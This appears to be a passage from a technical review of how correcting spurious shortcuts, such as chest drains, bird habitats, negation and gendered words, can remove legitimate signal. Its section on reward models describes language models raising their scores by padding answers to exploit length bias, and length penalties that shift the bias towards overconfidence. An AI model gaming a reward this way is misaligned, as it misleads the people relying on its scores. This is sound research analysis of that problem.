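The gap is sometimes smaller. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, the AUC on the NIH ChestX-ray14 collection was 84.0% with drains and 81.2% without.

To measure how much valid signal a correction removes, researchers would need images with and without the diagnosis, and in each group, images with and without a chest drain. The validation set in a common benchmark version of ChestX-ray14 contains only three of these four combinations.

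| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 300 | 204 |
| No pneumothorax | 0 | 10,714 |

In these data, every image with a drain is labelled pneumothorax, so relying on the drain never causes an error. This makes it impossible to measure how often a drain would cause a false alarm, or whether a correction has reduced such alarms. Nor can we test whether the model can tell a treated lung that is still collapsed from one that has re-expanded, which is what a doctor would want to know. If the corrected model detects fewer of the 300 treated cases, the labels alone can't show how much of the drop depended on the drain.

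The lack of images from patients with a drain and no pneumothorax also rules out some corrections. Retraining the final layer on equal numbers from each subgroup requires images from all four subgroups. So does the version of LEACE that equalises averages within each diagnosis, because it needs an average for each subgroup.

The right-hand column can still show collateral loss if a corrected model becomes worse at ranking the 204 untreated cases above the 10,714 others. He and colleagues made the same comparison on their New Zealand X-rays, and their result is the clearest recent measurement of how much a correction worsens predictions for patients without the artifact.

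Some images in their collection show a chest tube but no pneumothorax, so the missing patients do exist. Finding them automatically is risky. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), a coding agent built a drain detector that found every drain in its test set and was 97.1% accurate, so all its errors were false detections. At the same rate, it would wrongly report a drain in more than 300 of the 10,714 patients who have neither a drain nor a pneumothorax, and these patients would be misplaced in the empty cell for patients with a drain but no pneumothorax.

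Some researchers change the training data instead of deleting anything from the model. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, added annotations within the training images to reduce confounding by chest tubes. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* excluded every image with a drain and marked the location of each pneumothorax. Its two systems achieved AUCs above 94%. Excluding images with drains can remove many of the pneumothorax examples, since drains appeared in about half of them in an earlier dataset that the article discusses. The exclusion also leaves the systems' accuracy on patients with drains unknown.

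## Animal and plant images: backgrounds as ecological evidence

The marsh behind a sparrow is real evidence about the bird's species. Unlike a chest drain, which follows a diagnosis, the marsh was there before anyone identified the bird. All About Birds' *Building Skills The 4 Keys to Bird Identification* lists habitat as one of four keys to recognising a bird by sight, along with size and shape, colour pattern, and behaviour.

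Habitat helps most in telling apart species that look alike. Nguyen, Chen and Nguyen (2023), in *Leveraging Habitat Information for Fine-grained Bird Identification*, give several such pairs. The Acadian Flycatcher lives in swamps and the Least Flycatcher lives at the edges of woods. The Swamp Sparrow also lives in swamps, while the Chipping Sparrow favours back yards.

Suppose that 80% of Swamp Sparrow photographs show a marsh, compared with 5% of Chipping Sparrow photographs. In a blurred picture, the bird's body favours Chipping Sparrow by 3 to 1. A marsh in the background is 16 times as likely with a Swamp Sparrow, so the odds become 16 to 3 in favour of Swamp Sparrow, and its probability rises from 25% to 84%. In a sharp picture, the body might favour Chipping Sparrow by 1,000 to 1. The marsh would then leave the odds at more than 60 to 1, and the answer would stay the same. (These numbers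 are invented, and the calculation assumes that a species looks the same in every habitat.)

Backgrounds can also mislead. Ecologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which take a picture when an animal moves in front of them. In *Reviving the Context*, Pahuja, Tu and colleagues (2024) note that many species classifiers overfit to the backgrounds in their training images and do worse at new sites. But they also point out that a cat photographed in Africa is very unlikely to be a tiger. Deleting the background removes details that are useless at other sites, such as a fallen log in front of one camera, along with details that may remain informative there, such as the type of forest.

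### Teaching a network to ignore habitat

Nguyen and colleagues tested this kind of correction. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them into places where the species does not live, such as an albatross into a forest. They then trained two networks, ResNet-50 and TransFG, on a mixture of these pictures and the original photographs. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of ordinary training and this training on two collections, CUB (200 species) and NABirds (555 categories).

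| Test images | CUB, ResNet-50 | NABirds, ResNet-50 | CUB, TransFG | NABirds, TransFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 86.81 → 86.26 | 80.23 → 79.21 | 89.18 → 88.89 | 88.42 → 87.76 |
| Black background | 76.08 → 78.94 | 65.18 → 69.18 | 81.74 → 86.99 | 80.83 → 85.99 |
| Large black box over the bird | 60.41 → 58.84 | 51.48 → 49.06 | 77.42 → 77.56 | 76.67 → 74.60 |
| Bird erased | 5.51 → 3.45 | 3.77 → 1.64 | 6.02 → 5.99 | 7.34 → 3.69 |

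After this training, ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 0.55 points on CUB and 1.02 on NABirds. The CUB drop is about 32 of 5,794 test images, which could be chance, but accuracy fell in all four combinations of network and dataset. On black backgrounds, the same training raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 2.86 points on CUB and 4.00 on NABirds.

Pasting may affect a network in ways unrelated to habitat. As a comparison, Nguyen and colleagues also pasted birds into backgrounds from other photographs of the same species. On ordinary photographs, networks trained on these pictures beat the networks trained on irrelevant habitats by 0.5 to 1.5 points, which is a better estimate of how much habitat helps. The networks trained on same-species backgrounds also improved on black backgrounds, by up to 3.8 points, so part of the gain there came from practice with cut-out birds, which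 a network can get without learning to ignore habitat.

The loss is small partly because the correction was incomplete. Training included the original photographs, and the corrected ResNet-50 still identified the species correctly seven times as often as guessing would on CUB pictures with the bird erased.

### Small and hidden animals

Most photographs in such collections show the bird clearly, so the network can usually identify it without the habitat. Training on irrelevant habitats caused a larger loss of accuracy when the bird was harder to see. With a large black box over the bird, ResNet-50 lost 1.57 points on CUB and 2.42 on NABirds. TransFG lost 2.07 points on NABirds but nothing on CUB.

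Nguyen and colleagues also tested the networks on photographs from iNaturalist, where birds are often small, badly lit or partly hidden. On the NABirds categories, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 68.59% to 66.95% and TransFG's from 77.93% to 76.39%, both larger losses than on the original test set. The full effect is probably larger, because iNaturalist supplied the images for only 247 of the 555 categories. The loss is also better evidence that the networks had learned something about habitat that holds outside the original dataset, because the photographs come from a different source. For the CUB species, accuracy hardly changed.

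Flying birds seem to offer another test, since the sky gives little information about habitat. After ordinary training, ResNet-50 scored 72.68% on flying birds in NABirds and 81.16% on the other birds. But a bird in flight is hard to identify for other reasons too, and on CUB the gap was less than one percentage point.

Meivar and Avidan (2026) give further evidence on size in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*. They covered everything outside one object with grey in photographs of everyday scenes, then had ten networks search for another object of the same kind. On average, the networks kept 80% of their original accuracy for the largest third of objects but only 20% for the smallest third.

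Lost context explains only part of this. The grey fill itself changed the activations, even though Meivar and Avidan read them only from inside the object's outline. When a search failed, the object's activations had typically moved closer to those of things photographed against plain backgrounds, and a third of the wrong matches were kites. Pasting the object into a random real scene did at least as much harm as the grey fill in eight of the ten networks, so an unfamiliar setting can also do harm. Meivar and Avidan caution that their measure shows how much a network depends on context, but not whether that context is spurious.

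Small animals are common in camera-trap images and remain difficult to classify, as Ahumada, Beery and colleagues (2024) note in *To crop or not to crop*. A test on close-up photos of birds may therefore miss most of the damage a correction would do in the field.

Deleting the background did far more harm in a test on the behaviour of wild apes. *The PanAf-SBR Dataset* (2026) compares two networks, one trained and tested on camera-trap footage and the other on the same footage without backgrounds. Mean average precision, which combines results over many confidence thresholds and all behaviours, dropped from 49.72% to 28.11%. Yet at a fixed threshold of 0.5, precision, recall and F1 all rose, so a team that checked only these would have thought the deletion helped. Recognition worsened for almost every behaviour except three that involve contact or closeness between apes: touching, carrying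 and being carried.

### Whole images and crops

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, studied a simpler correction, cropping each image to the object. A general-purpose detector proposes boxes and scores each by how much its contents look like an object. The classifier then receives only the contents of the highest-scoring box.

Cropping considerably hurt performance on fungi. The score of BioCLIP, a network trained to match pictures of organisms to their names, fell from 18.58% to 13.64%, averaged over species. (These figures come from the paper's table; its text gives a loss of 6.8 points.) Janouskova and colleagues suggest that fungi depend strongly on their surroundings, and that a crop may also cut out neighbouring specimens of the same species.

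The table gives results for two other networks. SigLIP2, which matches images to text, had no extra training on crops. For ConvNeXt, the crop column comes from a copy trained on crops. The last column combines the two predictions using a rule described below.

| Images | Network | Whole image | Crop | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, everyday objects and animals | SigLIP2 | 82.12 | 77.15 | 82.41 |
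| Hard ImageNet, 15 classes closely tied to their backgrounds | SigLIP2 | 74.40 | 57.33 | 73.07 |
| Animals on common backgrounds | SigLIP2 | 91.95 | 90.96 | 92.58 |
| Animals on rare backgrounds | SigLIP2 | 82.42 | 83.02 | 84.31 |
| Fungi | ConvNeXt | 47.57 | 44.96 | 48.17 |
| Stanford Dogs, dog breeds | ConvNeXt | 72.42 | 77.51 | 78.19 |
| Spawrious, generated pictures of dogs | ConvNeXt | 37.91 | 94.31 | 82.95 |

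With cropping, SigLIP2 lost 4.97 points on ImageNet and 17.07 on Hard ImageNet, while ConvNeXt gained 56 points on Spawrious. These differences mix several effects, because a crop removes the surroundings but also enlarges the object, and it may miss the object entirely.

Enlarging the animal can by itself raise a network's score a lot. On animals with rare backgrounds, an ordinary ConvNeXt's score rose from 71.62% to 77.64% with object crops, and to 76.68% with simple centre crops. A network can therefore lose useful context and still score higher, because the crop shows the animal in more detail.

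### Lost context or a bad crop

To measure the harm from bad crops, Janouskova and colleagues gave the detector the correct label and had it look for that kind of object. They did this for ConvNeXt, with and without training on crops.

| Input | ImageNet | Hard ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image, ordinary network | 82.35 | 81.33 |
| Automatic crop, ordinary network | 82.23 | 76.40 |
| Label-guided crop, ordinary network | 83.68 | 66.27 |
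| Automatic crop, crop-trained network | 81.48 | 72.27 |
| Label-guided crop, crop-trained network | 85.95 | 80.93 |

On Hard ImageNet, the crop-trained network scored 9.06 points below the whole-image result with automatic crops, but only 0.40 points below it with label-guided crops. On this comparison, bad crops caused nearly all of the loss.

Better-aimed crops had the opposite effect on the ordinary network, lowering its accuracy on Hard ImageNet to 66.27%, 15 points below its score on whole images. This is possibly because the automatic method favours boxes on which the classifier is confident, and some of these may include useful surroundings. The ordinary network evidently depended on context for these classes, while the crop-trained network had learned to classify them almost without it. Much of the harm from removing a background may therefore occur because the network was never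 trained without one.

Label-guided crops understate the effect of losing context. An ImageNet photograph often contains several objects, and using the label to choose the box gives the classifier a hint, unavailable in practice, about which object to identify.

Janouskova and colleagues do not report the same test for SigLIP2 or BioCLIP. For SigLIP2, drawing one box around all the detected objects raised accuracy on Hard ImageNet from 57.33% to 68.67%. A larger box misses the object less often but also includes more of the surroundings, so the gain could come from either or both.

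In another experiment on fungi, Janouskova and colleagues had the detector look for "a mushroom", which helps it find the object without giving away the species. With a larger version of ConvNeXt, average accuracy was 43.50% on whole images and 44.00% on crops, so cropping did not reduce average accuracy. They then added the habitat that collectors had recorded for each specimen, multiplying the network's probability for each species by a factor reflecting how strongly that species is associated with that habitat in the data. This raised accuracy to 47.26% on whole images and 48.22% on crops.

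Habitat information therefore added about four points, and the whole-image network had not been getting it from the pixels. Comparing whole images with crops measures only the contextual information that a network already uses, which may be much less than the context contains.

### Combining the two predictions

Janouskova and colleagues' rule for combining predictions needs no training. Let *w*ₖ be the detector's score for box *k* and *p*ₖ the classifier's confidence in its answer for that box. The method picks the box with the largest product *w*ₖ*p*ₖ. It uses the answer from this box if

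*w*ₖ*p*ₖ > *w*₁*p*_F,

where *w*₁ is the highest score of any box and *p*_F is the classifier's confidence on the whole image. Otherwise it uses the whole-image answer. When the chosen box also has the highest score, the rule simply takes whichever answer is more confident.

In one photograph, the whole image gave "tennis ball" with 89% confidence and the crop gave "apple" with 99%. In another, the whole image gave "car" with 80% and the crop gave "plug" with 46%. The rule chose correctly both times.

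For SigLIP2, combining the two predictions recovered all of the loss on ImageNet and 15.7 of the 17.1 points on Hard ImageNet, and it beat each prediction alone on animals with rare backgrounds. On fungi, it did slightly better than using whole images for both BioCLIP and ConvNeXt. Janouskova and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to ensembling, since two predictions combined often do better than one, regardless of what they contain.

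The rule works less well when the whole-image network is confidently wrong. On Spawrious, the rule kept 45 of the 56 points that cropping had gained. The background in that dataset predicted the breed in training but led the network to wrong answers in testing, and the rule cannot detect such a change.

### Why pasted backgrounds hide the loss

Waterbirds and Spawrious are popular tests of shortcut corrections, but neither can show what a model loses when it stops using habitat. On Waterbirds, cropping raised overall accuracy from 94.0% to 96.3% and worst-subgroup accuracy from 88.5% to 92.1%. Waterbirds uses the same CUB birds on which Nguyen and colleagues found a small loss.

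The results differ because the pasted backgrounds in Waterbirds come from Places, a separate collection of scenes, as *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (2023) explains. Pasting them in removed the natural habitat before anyone applied a correction. When bird and background are unrelated in the test images, the background carries no legitimate signal. In the sparrow example, a marsh would be equally likely behind either species, so the probability of Swamp Sparrow would stay at 25%. The task is also much easier, because a model only has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, not two similar sparrows from each other.

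Waterbirds can still reveal damage to the bird's own features, as it did for LEACE. But a model could lose all its information about habitat without scoring lower on Waterbirds, so the gain from the sparse autoencoder does not show that backgrounds are useless.

Cropping the Spawrious images removed no ecological evidence, because dog breeds have no natural habitat. The gain from cropping also depends on the network. ResNet-50 scored 80.90% on whole images and gained 15.5 points from cropping, while ConvNeXt gained 56. Janouskova and colleagues found that ConvNeXt's accuracy on whole images varied a lot between saved versions.

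The animals on common and rare backgrounds are a fairer test because the images are real photographs from iNaturalist. Cropping lowered SigLIP2's accuracy by 0.99 points on the common backgrounds and raised it by 0.60 points on the rare ones. It would therefore lower overall accuracy wherever more than about 38% of photographs have common backgrounds. This split isn't neutral either, because the dataset's creators chose the two kinds of background partly by how well another network, CLIP, performed on them.

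### Recognising individual animals

Ecologists also use photographs to track individual animals. The background can show where an animal lives, but also that two photographs were taken on the same outing.

Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, measured how well 16 models matched photographs of 31 jaguars. They divided each model's score on backgrounds alone by its score on cut-out jaguars. They filled in the hole each jaguar left in the background, because a jaguar-shaped gap would still reveal the animal's pose and the framing. Three models had a ratio above 1, so they matched individuals better from the background than from the jaguar itself. The ratio was 1.03 for a general-purpose network and 0.52 for a network of the same design trained on wildlife. The ratio doesn't show whether the background information reflects a jaguar's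 territory, which would be legitimate signal, or the circumstances of one trip.

Picek, Neumann and Matas (2024), in *Animal Identification with Independent Foreground and Background Modeling*, then separated the two kinds of information. They used 6,743 camera-trap images of 103 lynx, training on pictures from before 2020 and testing on later ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and a "new location" is one where no training image showed that lynx.

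| Information used | All test images | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 49.7 | 13.9 |
| Background only | 27.1 | 3.5 |
| Lynx only | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| Lynx only, adjusted confidence | 52.5 | 19.1 |
| Lynx with the camera's location written on the image | 52.1 | 11.0 |
| Lynx only, adjusted confidence, plus home location | 59.7 | 17.7 |
| Lynx only, adjusted confidence, plus last known location | 60.9 | 19.6 |

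When Picek and colleagues removed the background, overall accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, and accuracy at new locations rose by 2.4. These figures alone understate the value of the location information that a background can carry. When the researchers then supplied the location separately, overall accuracy rose by 8.4 points.

Their method multiplies two numbers for each lynx *k*. One is the network's probability for *k* based only on the animal's pixels. The other is

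exp(−*α*‖*H*ₖ − *l*‖) / *Z*,

where *l* is the camera's location, *H*ₖ is the place where the training images most often show that lynx, *α* sets how quickly the value falls with distance, and *Z* makes the values add up to 1. A lynx photographed far from its usual place needs stronger evidence from its coat. The best version replaces *H*ₖ with the lynx's last known location and updates it after each identification.

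The multiplication works only if the network's confidence is reliable. Picek and colleagues therefore trained the network to give less extreme probabilities when it was unsure, especially for lynx with few training photographs. This is the adjusted confidence in the table.

Excluding the background from the network's input also matters. Without the confidence adjustment, adding the last known location lowered the whole-image network's accuracy from 49.7% to 42.3% but raised the lynx-only network's from 49.3% to 57.1%. The whole-image network had probably used the location already, so the multiplication counted the same evidence twice.

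Writing the location on the image raised overall accuracy from 49.3% to 52.1% but lowered accuracy at new locations from 16.3% to 11.0%, because the network could treat the text as another shortcut. When a separate location term supplied similar information, accuracy at new locations stayed near 19%. That is still low, and adapting to new locations is a separate problem.

The method does not require coordinates. When Picek and colleagues estimated the location from the background pixels, the last-known-location version reached 57.1%, which kept more than half of the gain. The correction had removed these pixels from the network's input, but a separate model could still use them.

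For sea turtles, the measured loss from removing the background depended heavily on the training method. In Picek and colleagues' tests on 438 turtles, removing the background raised accuracy from 16.5% to 21.6%. In earlier work on the same collection, with a different training loss, it lowered accuracy from 17.1% to 14.3%. The photographs had no precise locations, so Picek and colleagues used the date instead, favouring turtles that divers had seen recently. Together with the confidence adjustment, this raised accuracy to 25.7%.

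## Text models: negation, gendered words and answer length

In natural language inference, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The word "not" is a well-known shortcut in this task. Crowdworkers who wrote training examples often produced a contradiction by negating the first sentence, so a classifier can score well by answering "contradiction" whenever it detects a negation. An ecologist can cut an animal out of a photograph and supply its location separately, but nobody can separate "not" from a sentence in this way, because the rest of the sentence depends on it.

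### Irrelevant and necessary words

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish shortcuts that can affect the label, such as negation, from those that have no bearing on it. "Sales did not rise" contradicts "Sales rose" only because of the "not". In film reviews, the name Spielberg may appear more often with praise, but replacing it with another director's name doesn't change the sentiment.

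Two probabilities separate the cases. Let *Y*(·) be the label an example would have after an edit to the feature *X*. The probability of necessity, PN, and the probability of sufficiency, PS, are

PN = *p*(*Y*(*X* ≠ *x*) ≠ *y* | *X* = *x*, *Y* = *y*)

PS = *p*(*Y*(*X* = *x*) = *y* | *X* ≠ *x*, *Y* ≠ *y*).

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a contradiction containing "not" stops being a contradiction when another suitable word replaces "not". The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding "not" to a sentence pair that isn't a contradiction makes it one. A negation word has a high PN and a low PS, so the answer depends on both the negation word and the words around it. A director's name in a film review has a low PN and a low PS. These values are averages, so individual cases can differ. For example, the word "Titanic" matters in a review that calls a film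 as good as *Titanic*.

The mere presence of "not" is a shortcut, but its effect on the meaning of a sentence is a core feature. A model can ignore directors' names without losing anything, but if it ignored "not", it would treat "Sales rose" and "Sales did not rise" alike and could not do the task.

### What removal does to each kind

Joshi and colleagues tested removal on the language model RoBERTa-large. Their irrelevant cue was a "!!" added to the end of the second sentence. Their necessary cue was word overlap, the share of the second sentence's words that also occur in the first, rather than negation. Overlap is necessary because replacing a shared word usually changes the label. For example, "The actor paid the doctor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor", but "The teacher paid the doctor" does not.

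They first subsampled the training data so that neither "!!" nor overlap between the two sentences predicted the label. Then they used iterative nullspace projection to erase each cue and trained new linear classifiers on what remained, one for the task and one for the cue. Erasing "!!" had no significant effect on task accuracy. Overlap became hard to detect only after about 300 rounds, and task accuracy dropped sharply at the same point. These results are for the subgroups that removal affected most, such as pairs with high overlap where the second sentence does not follow from the first.

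Kumar and colleagues traced similar damage to a correlation between concept and label, but here the researchers had removed that correlation. Joshi and colleagues argue that the network combines overlap with other features, so deleting overlap also deletes the combination. However, 300 rounds of deletion remove a large part of a 1,024-unit layer. A control that deletes the same number of random directions would show how much of the damage comes from that alone.

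A synthetic task shows why balancing the data does not make it safe to delete a cue the model needs. Each input is a list of ten integers, and the label is 1 if either the first two integers match or the list contains the integer 2, but not both. If both labels are equally common and 2 appears in half the lists with each label, its presence is uncorrelated with the label. A model that cannot detect it can still only guess.

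Small networks trained on this task encoded the 2 clearly at every level of correlation. When the label depended only on the matching integers, the 2 became harder to extract as its correlation with the label weakened. On real text, subsampling gave similar results. It cut a measure of how easily a probe could extract "!!" from 47.6 to 10.2, but barely changed the measure for overlap, which went from 3.5 to 3.6. Two methods that reweight the loss had little effect on "!!". A probe that still finds a cue after a correction may therefore be detecting information the model needs to answer correctly.

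Reliance on a cue is also hard to measure when the model needs that cue. Researchers can swap directors' names and check that the prediction stays the same, but they can't test "not" this way, because a good model should change its answer when the word is removed. They usually compare examples that share the cue but differ in label, though these examples can be harder for other reasons. In the HANS test set, every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. RoBERTa-large recognised 56.2% of the HANS cases where the second sentence does not follow from the first, compared with 93.6% on high-overlap pairs from MNLI, the model's original dataset. Part of this gap reflects unfamiliar grammar, because HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives.

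### Gendered words

SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024, works with a sparse autoencoder's features, as does the correction that Ahsan and colleagues used on images. It finds the features that most affect a classifier's accuracy, and a person judges which of them are irrelevant to the task. The method sets those to zero, and the classifier can then be trained further.

The original test used biographies of nurses and professors. Gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data but was unrelated to it in the test data. Critics later reran the experiment without parts of the method, and also tried deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the training text. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with dashes for unreported figures.

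| Classifier | All biographies | Worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased data | 63 | – |
| SHIFT, all 55 chosen features deleted | 88.5 | 76 |
| Only the 10 features at the word-embedding stage deleted | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Only the other features deleted | 84 | 58.5 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93 | – |
| Gendered words deleted, classifier at layer 4 | 86.5 | – |
| Gendered words deleted, classifier at layer 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |
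| Trained on unbiased data | 93 | – |

Ten features in the embedding stage, which represents individual words before the model uses their context, account for most of the improvement. Deleting the gendered words worked as well as SHIFT, but only when the critics moved the classifier from the original layer 4 to layer 1. They concluded that the dataset was too simple to test the method, not that the method was bad. A program can remove most of the gender information in this dataset by deleting words, much as it could delete a director's name, so success here is little evidence of how a method would handle cues that are part of the meaning.

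Both measures in the table come from a test where gender is no help. After further training, SHIFT matched a classifier trained on unbiased data, so the deletions destroyed little that this task needed. But nurses and professors are easy to tell apart, and a model that could no longer tell surgeons from physicians could score just as well. Kumar and colleagues' test on a classifier that never relied on the shortcut would help detect such damage.

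Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, counted the damage to correct answers. They asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. Swapping one gendered word changed between 9.7% and 53.5% of the answers, depending on the disease. Their correction tracks the model's preference for "yes" or "no" from layer to layer. It strengthens a preference that grows, counteracts a preference for "yes" that doesn't grow, and makes no change if early and late layers disagree.

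The correction fixed 17.7% of errors and broke 1.3% of correct answers. Because correct answers outnumbered errors by more than six to one, this meant roughly 390 answers fixed and 190 broken. For hypertension, the share of answers that changed with the gendered word fell from 53.5% to 38.0%. A prompt asking for an objective assessment fixed more errors, 20.5%, but broke 3.6% of correct answers, leaving 83 more answers wrong than before. An audit based only on gender swaps would not detect this increase in errors.

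### Answer length in reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. Reward models often favour long answers. This preference is partly legitimate, since a longer answer can contain more information, but it is also partly a shortcut that lets a language model raise its score by padding.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) survey 30 works on correcting such biases. They classify a correction by training or selecting answers with the reward model before and after the correction, then checking whether the answers' true quality changed and whether some other spurious feature shifted.

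| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

A further category covers corrections whose outcome depends on the data used to estimate them. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish success from overcorrection or substitution, even if the true quality of every answer is known. This is because training moves the language model towards answers that may be rare in the fixed set. None of the 30 works reports enough to establish a successful mitigation. Five show quality falling in at least one setting, twelve report a gain without measuring enough other features, and thirteen are undetermined.

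Overcorrection can mean that the correction was too strong or that it removed real information. The survey recommends subtracting various fractions of length's contribution to the score, rather than all of it. If one of them improves the answers, the original correction was too strong. If none does, length carried information about quality.

The survey also states that aggressive length corrections in recent reward models reversed the bias and reduced correctness. It cites *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the survey. Fein and colleagues had five reward models choose between a correct and a wrong answer to school mathematics questions. The correct answer was either concise, averaging 171 words, or padded, averaging 477. An older model picked the correct answer much more often when it was padded, but several newer models, whose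 developers had curated the training data against verbosity, picked it less often.

That experiment compares finished models, so it can't show that the curation caused the reversal. The reversal also doesn't extend to all questions. When Lamparth and colleagues scored answers to general prompts, three of the four newer models still favoured longer answers, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.13.

Better evidence comes from comparing the same system with and without a correction. The survey describes an experiment by Singhal and colleagues (2024) that balanced the training pairs by length. On one dataset, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, while accuracy at predicting human preferences fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On another, accuracy fell by 8.1 points, yet judges preferred the resulting language model 57% of the time. Bu and colleagues (2025) tested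 the same balancing, and their judge preferred the uncorrected language model by 45% to 25%. They also tested a correction that learns how much length should count for each prompt. The judge preferred the language model with this correction by 37% to 28%, and its answers were still shorter.

Lamparth and colleagues also tested a correction that fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. Across all answers to general prompts, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But a reward model is used to choose between answers to the same prompt, and among such answers three of the four newer models switched from favouring longer ones to favouring shorter ones. This reversal doesn't always reduce quality, since one of the three then selected slightly worse answers, one selected slightly better answers, and the third showed no clear change.

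A projection did less harm to accuracy on mathematics. Fein and colleagues projected out the mean difference between padded and concise versions of the same correct answers. Because both versions answered the same question correctly, this direction was unlikely to track quality. When each reward model chose the best of 64 answers, the projection raised the older model's accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4% and changed the others' by at most 0.2 points. On general prompts, it improved the selected answers for four models and made them worse for one.

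Penalising length during training can do much more damage. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward that fell by λ for every 100 tokens, using four random seeds for each value of λ.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open-ended trivia | 56% | 52% | 41% |
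| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

They classify the result at λ = 8 as harmful substitution, with overconfidence replacing length. The mechanism is plausible, since hedging makes answers longer and reward models tend to penalise it anyway. However, they did not test whether the reward for confidence caused the fall in accuracy, and stated confidence rose by only four points. The multiple-choice test alone would not have shown the fall, which is significant but uncertain in size, with a 95% interval for trivia accuracy at λ = 8 of 29% to 52%.

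### When correction is cheap

Two recent studies report corrections that appear to do little damage. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, measures entanglement as |cos(*w*_c, *w*_s)|, where *w*_c and *w*_s are the weights of linear probes for the label and the shortcut. Singh adds a training penalty for alignment between the two directions, and tested it on two models with about a billion parameters each, using training data in which 99% of examples followed the shortcut.

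The shortcut in one sentiment task was capital letters for negative reviews, and in the other it was a prefix naming a different speaker for each class. In the third task, MNLI, the shortcut was word overlap. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after adding the penalty.

| Shortcut | Model | Shortcut absent or uninformative | Shortcut matches the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 69.6 → 79.6 | 99.8 → 99.9 |
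| Capitals | Gemma | 61.2 → 71.2 | 98.6 → 98.5 |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0 → 85.8 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2 → 88.0 | 99.7 → 99.6 |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2 → 90.2 | 95.2 → 95.0 |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3 → 91.3 | 94.3 → 93.9 |

Singh concludes that correction helps mainly where shortcut and label are entangled. Before the penalty, the cosine was 0.28 and 0.23 for capitals but below 0.01 for the speaker prefix. Overlap fits this conclusion less well, because it benefited from correction and the prefix did not, although their cosines covered nearly the same range (about 0.1 to 0.15 in Llama) in the runs that tracked them throughout training. The gains also need replication, because the comparison used one random seed and four separate pairs of runs all differed by exactly 10.0 points.

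If the gains for overlap hold up, they don't contradict the damage Joshi and colleagues found. Singh's penalty discourages predicting the label from overlap alone but does not require the model to discard information about overlap, so the model can still combine it with other evidence.

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, correct a model after fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a general model to a task. They subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and split the difference Δ*W* into components by singular value decomposition:

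Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

The components are ordered from the largest σ to the smallest. Sun and Troitskii keep the first few, discard the rest and add the result back to the original weights. They suggest that the large components contain broadly useful patterns and the small ones contain shortcuts.

They tried this on three models and four datasets, keeping between 5% and 20% of the components. The accuracy gap between examples that follow the shortcut and examples that go against it shrank by 23% to 68% across all 12 combinations. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points each time, but only because they chose the cut-off that shrank the gap most while keeping the loss below 2 points. Choosing that cut-off also requires group labels, although the truncation itself does not.

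Discarding components also moves the model back towards its original weights, which may explain part of the improvement. In an extreme case from Sun and Troitskii, a marker in film reviews predicted the label perfectly during fine-tuning. Discarding components raised accuracy on balanced test data from 51% to 87%, close to the original model's 88%. For the other datasets, they do not separate the effect of moving back towards the original weights from selective removal of the shortcut.

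The gap can also shrink partly because accuracy falls on the examples that follow the shortcut. For example, if accuracy fell from 95% to 86% on those examples and rose from 65% to 74% on an equal number that don't follow it, the gap would shrink by 60% while average accuracy stayed at 80%. The largest reduction in the gap came on CivilComments, where the shortcut is the mention of an identity group in an online comment. Khani and Liang found that such words are sometimes real evidence of toxicity, so part of a similar drop in accuracy there could come from losing legitimate signal.

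## When the correlated cue should be kept

A cue can carry legitimate signal and still be bad for a model to use. Minority groups receive a lot of online abuse, so comments that mention them are more often toxic. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, call this link true and stable, but a filter that relies on it will also penalise harmless comments about those groups. Conversely, a cue can be useful even if it doesn't cause what it predicts. Bright nights and high tides both follow the moon, so a forecaster could use one to predict the other.

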